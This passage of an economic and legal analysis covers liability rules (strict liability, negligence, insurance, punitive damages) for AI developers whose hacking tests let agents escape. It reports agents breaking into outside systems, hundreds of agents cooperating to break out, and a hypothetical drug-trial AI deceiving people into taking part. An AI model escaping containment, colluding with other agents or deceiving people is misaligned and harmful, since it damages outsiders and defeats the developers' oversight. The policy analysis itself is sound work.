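If neither Hugging Face nor Nvidia sues, OpenAI will keep the money it might have paid in damages, and every developer planning a hacking test can take that into account. Weil would put liability at the centre of AI policy, while van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Either way, liability prevents break-ins only if it changes what developers do before a test starts.

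### Shavell's accident model

Economists compare liability rules with a model that Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calls the amount spent on care x, the probability of an accident at that level of care p(x), and the harm h. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Society wants the lowest total of

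x + p(x)h

This total counts the cost of care as well as the harm, so the best result usually leaves some risk.

Suppose a developer plans one hacking test and can choose among four levels of containment. An escape would do $200 million of harm to outsiders. Suppose also, for now, that the developer would pay for all the harm a court held it liable for. These figures are invented. Under negligence, the court sets reasonable care at $6 million of containment spending.

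| Spent on containment | Chance of escape | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| $2m | 4% | $8m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $6m | 1% | $2m | $8m | $8m | $6m |
| $12m | 0.5% | $1m | $13m | $13m | $12m |

Society does best when the developer spends $6 million on containment. The Hand formula, applied to each increase in spending, shows why. Going from $2 million to $6 million costs $4 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm, while going from $6 million to $12 million costs another $6 million and prevents only $1 million more.

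Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the containment and the harm, so its costs match society's and it spends $6 million. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it spent less than $6 million on containment. Spending that much removes its liability and spending more gains it nothing, so it spends $6 million under this rule too. The economist John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that both rules lead to the right level of care if courts set the standard correctly.

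Setting the negligence standard correctly takes a lot of information. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out what the developer should have spent and what the developer did spend. If every developer spent $2 million and the court accepted that custom as reasonable, developers would go on spending $2 million. An excessive standard does less damage in this example. If the court demanded $12 million, the developer would do better to spend $6 million and accept liability for the occasional escape, at an expected total cost of $8 million, than to comply.

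Courts also cannot observe every kind of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For a hacking test, it might be how carefully the on-call engineer reads a weekend alert. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to take even the precautions that no court could check. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) describes this as one of the rule's main advantages.

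### Whether to run the test at all

The two rules differ more in how many tests a developer runs. Suppose a test is worth $7 million to the developer. Under negligence, the developer spends $6 million on containment, owes nothing if an agent escapes anyway, and gains $1 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $2 million in damages, so it cancels the test to avoid losing $1 million. Cancelling is the right decision because society would also lose $1 million if the test went ahead.

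*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) develops this point about the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity people do. Negligence allows too much of it because a careful developer does not pay for the harm that remains. The more harm remains, the more this matters. In the example, the choice of rule affects only tests worth between $6 million and $8 million, and that range would almost vanish if $6 million bought near-perfect containment.

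Ramakrishnan's point that going ahead can itself be careless narrows this difference, because how much someone does and how carefully they do it are not sharply separate. He seems right about a single decision, such as OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July, but is less convincing about the number of tests a developer runs. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and it is hard to imagine a jury deciding that 100,000 would have been enough.

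If the test also produces safety knowledge worth $3 million to other developers and the public, it is worth $10 million to society. It costs $8 million, so it should go ahead. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would still stop such a test, because the developer receives only $7 million of the benefit.

Shavell, like Weil, would keep strict liability and add a subsidy. Here, a subsidy of more than $1 million would be enough. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could design a subsidy for each useful thing a chatbot does, but a hacking test is a separate event with a definite result. A public body could pay for the results once the developer had published them.

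### When the developer expects to pay a quarter of the harm

So far we have assumed that the developer pays in full. In practice it might not, because victims may never discover the break-in, courts exclude many financial losses, and the developer may run out of money. Some victims will also find a lawsuit too expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A company that lost $50,000 will not spend $200,000 on lawyers, even if the threat of its suit would have prevented the break-in.

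Suppose that, for one or more of these reasons, the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it is liable for, or an average of $50 million per escape.

| Spent on containment | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5m | $5m |
| $2m | $4m | $4m |
| $6m | $6.5m | $6m |
| $12m | $12.25m | $12m |

The developer now spends $2 million under both rules. The chance of an escape rises from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, and the total cost to society rises from $8 million to $10 million.

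If the shortfall is smaller, negligence keeps containment spending up somewhat better than strict liability does. Suppose the developer expects to pay 60 per cent of the harm. Under strict liability it cuts its spending to $2 million, because its total cost is then $6.8 million, compared with $7.2 million for the better containment. Under negligence it still spends $6 million, which is less than $6.8 million, because meeting the required standard ends its liability completely. Under strict liability the same spending only makes a payment less likely. In this example, the developer keeps spending $6 million under negligence as long as it expects to pay more than half the harm, but under strict liability it must expect to pay more than two thirds.

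Shared responsibility can have a similar effect. If a developer and a contractor such as Irregular were both strictly liable and each expected to pay half the damages, each would have too little reason to improve containment. Under negligence, if one had been careful and the other careless, the careless one would pay all the damages. But because the two have a contract, they could avoid the problem under either rule by agreeing beforehand on who will take which precautions.

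### Multiplied damages

If the developer pays too little because victims rarely detect escapes, courts can raise the damages in the cases that victims do detect. Shavell's formula divides the harm by the probability that the developer will have to pay. If one escape in four leads to a judgment, the developer should pay four times the $200 million harm, or $800 million. Its average payment per escape is then $200 million again, and it goes back to spending $6 million on containment.

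Multiplying damages doesn't change what a developer with only $50 million spends on containment. It loses $50 million whether the judgment is for $200 million or $800 million, so it still spends $2 million. Limited assets can also combine with the problem that some escapes never lead to a judgment. A developer with $300 million could pay ordinary damages of $200 million but not the multiplied $800 million. If only one escape in four leads to a judgment, it pays an average of $75 million per escape, and it also spends $2 million on containment.

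American law allows some of this through punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Quadrupled damages fit within that limit because the punitive part is three times the compensation. California's requirement of malice, oppression or fraud is a bigger obstacle. Consciously disregarding other people's safety can count as malice, but ordinary carelessness cannot, even if the escape was hard to detect.

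Shavell would reserve multiplied damages for harm that is likely to go undetected. The Medicare break-in fits that description better than the Hugging Face breach, which the victim detected itself.

### Does insolvency matter for today's developers?

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Ramakrishnan treats this as an argument for negligence, at least where AI could cause a catastrophe. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on safety and leave a 1 per cent risk, $50 million and leave 0.5 per cent, or $200 million and leave 0.1 per cent. Society would prefer the last option. But a strictly liable developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected totals for safety and damages are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, and it chooses to spend $10 million on safety.

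Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would do better, because more care improves the developer's chance of avoiding liability altogether. His figures support this only if the required care isn't too expensive. If the court required the $50 million plan, the developer would adopt it, since the alternative costs $60 million. If the court required the $200 million plan, the developer would be better off spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practice offers some protection from ruin.

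The escapes of 2026 were far smaller than this. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic could also pay a $200 million judgment. For the four companies whose agents broke out, the shortfall is much more likely to come from undetected break-ins, unrecoverable losses and victims who decide not to sue than from insolvency. Insolvency would matter if an agent disabled a power grid or a large part of the health system.

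Limited assets could become a problem sooner for smaller companies. Irregular announced $80 million of funding in 2025. A contractor of that size, if it were the only defendant, would have much less reason to prevent a $200 million loss than one of its customers would in the same position. Shavell's remedy is to make the larger company liable for harm the smaller one causes, which gives the larger company a reason to supervise the work.

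### Premiums that follow containment

Liability insurance can restore or remove the developer's incentive to spend on containment, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the premium equals the expected harm, which is $8 million if the developer spends $2 million on containment and $2 million if it spends $6 million. Spending the extra $4 million saves the developer $6 million in premiums, so it improves containment. If the insurer can't tell good containment from bad and charges a flat $8 million, better containment doesn't lower the premium, so the developer spends nothing on it.

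Insurers that cannot observe a customer's precautions usually make the customer pay part of any loss. If the developer had to pay the first $50 million itself, it would have the same incentive as the developer that expects to pay a quarter of the harm, and would spend $2 million on containment.

The same reasoning applies to compulsory insurance. A developer with $50 million has little reason to buy $200 million of cover, because most of it would protect victims rather than the developer. If the law requires full cover at a premium that falls as containment improves, the developer spends $6 million on containment and pays a $2 million premium, which it can afford. If the premium is flat, the developer spends nothing on containment, down from $2 million without the law. The concern that insurance reduces care is an old one, and Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance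 altogether.

Weil and colleagues want insurance premiums to depend on safety standards and certification, and compare this to the discounts car insurers give safe drivers. That requires insurers to judge containment well. A government could instead tax each test according to its expected harm, which would work even for a company that could never pay for the actual harm. But the government would have the same difficulty estimating the risk.

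### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He therefore wants courts to act earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. Hugging Face could make a similar argument about the hundreds of agents that cooperated and broke out of a test.

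The size of the payment depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one, courts would have to charge $1 billion per near miss to cover the risk, which the largest developers could pay. If there are only ten, the charge would have to be $100 billion, which could ruin the company without covering the risk. Weil uses the same two ratios to explain the limits of his scheme. He accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that it can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones are linked to them.

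A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. For instance, it could train agents not to leave messages where anyone would find them, without making the agents less likely to break out. Courts could partly guard against this by charging developers most for the near misses that precautions against a catastrophe would also have prevented. But courts would need to know which near misses those were and how likely a catastrophe had been, and experts disagree widely about both.

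The Supreme Court's cases help Weil only a little. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), however, it explained that the potential harm had to be to the claimant, and forbade juries to punish a defendant directly for injuring other people. A court could therefore consider what else the agents might have done to Hugging Face, but probably not what they might have done to anyone else. A fine payable to the state would avoid this limit.

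### Would developers stop looking?

Liability could also make developers less willing to find out what their agents have done. Ramakrishnan points out that when a company investigates its own risks, it produces evidence that it caused harm and knew of the danger, and evidence that it knew can expose it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive.

Suppose a developer suspects that an agent escaped during an old test and did $200 million of harm. If it searches its records and tells the victim, it pays $200 million. If it does nothing, there is a one-in-four chance that the victim finds out and wins, so it expects to pay $50 million. Searching and telling the victim therefore raises its expected payment by $150 million, even if the search itself is free.

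Multiplying all damages by four would make this worse, because the honest developer would then pay $800 million and the silent one would expect to pay $200 million. The multiplier has to apply only to escapes that the developer failed to report. It also has to be larger than four, since at four the developer gains nothing by reporting. If damages are five times the harm for unreported escapes and equal to the harm for reported ones, a developer expects to pay $250 million if it stays silent and $200 million if it reports. It also has the right incentive to contain its agents, since it expects to pay for the full harm.

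Ramakrishnan thinks a general switch to strict liability would not help. The developer would still want to avoid evidence that its system caused the harm, and it could no longer use a diligent investigation to show that it had been careful. In his example, a developer can run a model on its own servers, where logs may later prove that the model was used in an attack, or let people download it, which may make this impossible to prove. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer releasing the model for download, which is riskier. Under negligence, choosing that release without a good reason could at least count against the developer.

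The immunity that Haykel describes addresses the same fear, but it removes the threat of damages that makes developers spend on containment. The problem may also be smaller than the theory suggests. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and notified the organisations it found. But it did so in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public, when refusing to look would have attracted suspicion.

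### Developers in a race

Weil concedes that races between developers can distort their decisions. In the example of the developer that pays for all the harm, the $6 million containment might also delay its next model by a few weeks. The developer would lose $3 million because a rival would reach customers first, but most of that would be the rival's gain, so society would lose little.

Under strict liability, good containment now costs the developer $11 million: $6 million in spending, $3 million in lost business and $2 million in expected damages. Weaker containment costs $10 million in total, including $2 million in spending, so the developer chooses it. Under negligence, the developer stays with good containment, which costs $9 million. If the delay cost it $5 million in lost business instead of $3 million, it would choose weaker containment under either rule. A court that accepted commercial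 urgency as an excuse would further weaken the incentive for good containment under negligence.

If both companies answer to the same courts, liability also raises the rival's costs and so reduces the advantage of being careless. This works for the four American companies whose agents escaped in 2026, but less well against a foreign developer with no assets where its victims live. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

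### What a misuse statute rewards

Computer misuse statutes create a different incentive, because most claims depend on what the developer knew or intended. Suppose a developer were liable only if its staff knew that an agent was inside an outsider's system and let it continue. An alert would give them a strong reason to stop the test immediately, but the developer would have no reason to pay for the monitor that produced the alert. Without a monitor, nobody would know about the escape, so the developer would not be liable even if it had spent nothing on containment.

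The rule on wilful blindness would seldom catch a developer that had simply never installed monitoring, and the injunction that LASST wants has the same weakness. Negligence fills much of this gap because a jury can treat the lack of monitoring as evidence of carelessness. If victims can bring both claims, developers have a reason to monitor their agents as well as to stop them.

### Evidence from other hazardous industries

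The best evidence comes from pollution, which, like an escape, mostly harms people who have no contract with the company responsible. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some federal courts had already applied a similar rule, so the decision changed the law for some companies but not others. Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared the two groups in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) and found that toxic emissions rose 5 to 9 per cent at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The increase seemed to come from lower spending on pollution controls, not from higher production.

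This is fairly direct evidence that liability affects spending on something like containment. It also suggests that developers might take less care if they could move hacking tests into a subsidiary or a small contractor. Companies have apparently made such moves before. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. The study does not show how many accidents companies had.

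Michigan's underground fuel tanks provide a test of whether risk-based insurance premiums reduce accidents. A state fund used to pay for cleaning up leaks, and owners contributed the same whatever the condition of their tanks. When the fund closed in the 1990s, owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied 14 years of records from individual sites and found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, preventing over 3,000 in eight years. Those insurers could see a tank's age and design, which were known to predict leaks, but nobody yet has a comparable list of predictors for AI containment failures.

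Other studies are less favourable to liability. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), compared American states that limited lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 with states that did not. They estimated that the limits led to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road accidents. One explanation they offer is that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. That supports Ramakrishnan's concern about benefits to others, but it applies more to products people buy than to a company's internal tests.

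Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that bad publicity from a lawsuit deters companies more than the damages do. That publicity may protect strangers less than customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies caught polluting lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of that loss can have come from damage to their reputations. If the same is true of escapes, a developer whose customers are unharmed will mainly respond to what it has to pay.

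Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. In that field, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied a duty to disclose rather than a duty to pay in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). American states began requiring companies to notify people of data breaches at different times, and the researchers used those differences to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent on average. Some of that reduction may have come from people protecting themselves after being warned. The organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered could not do this until the developers told them.
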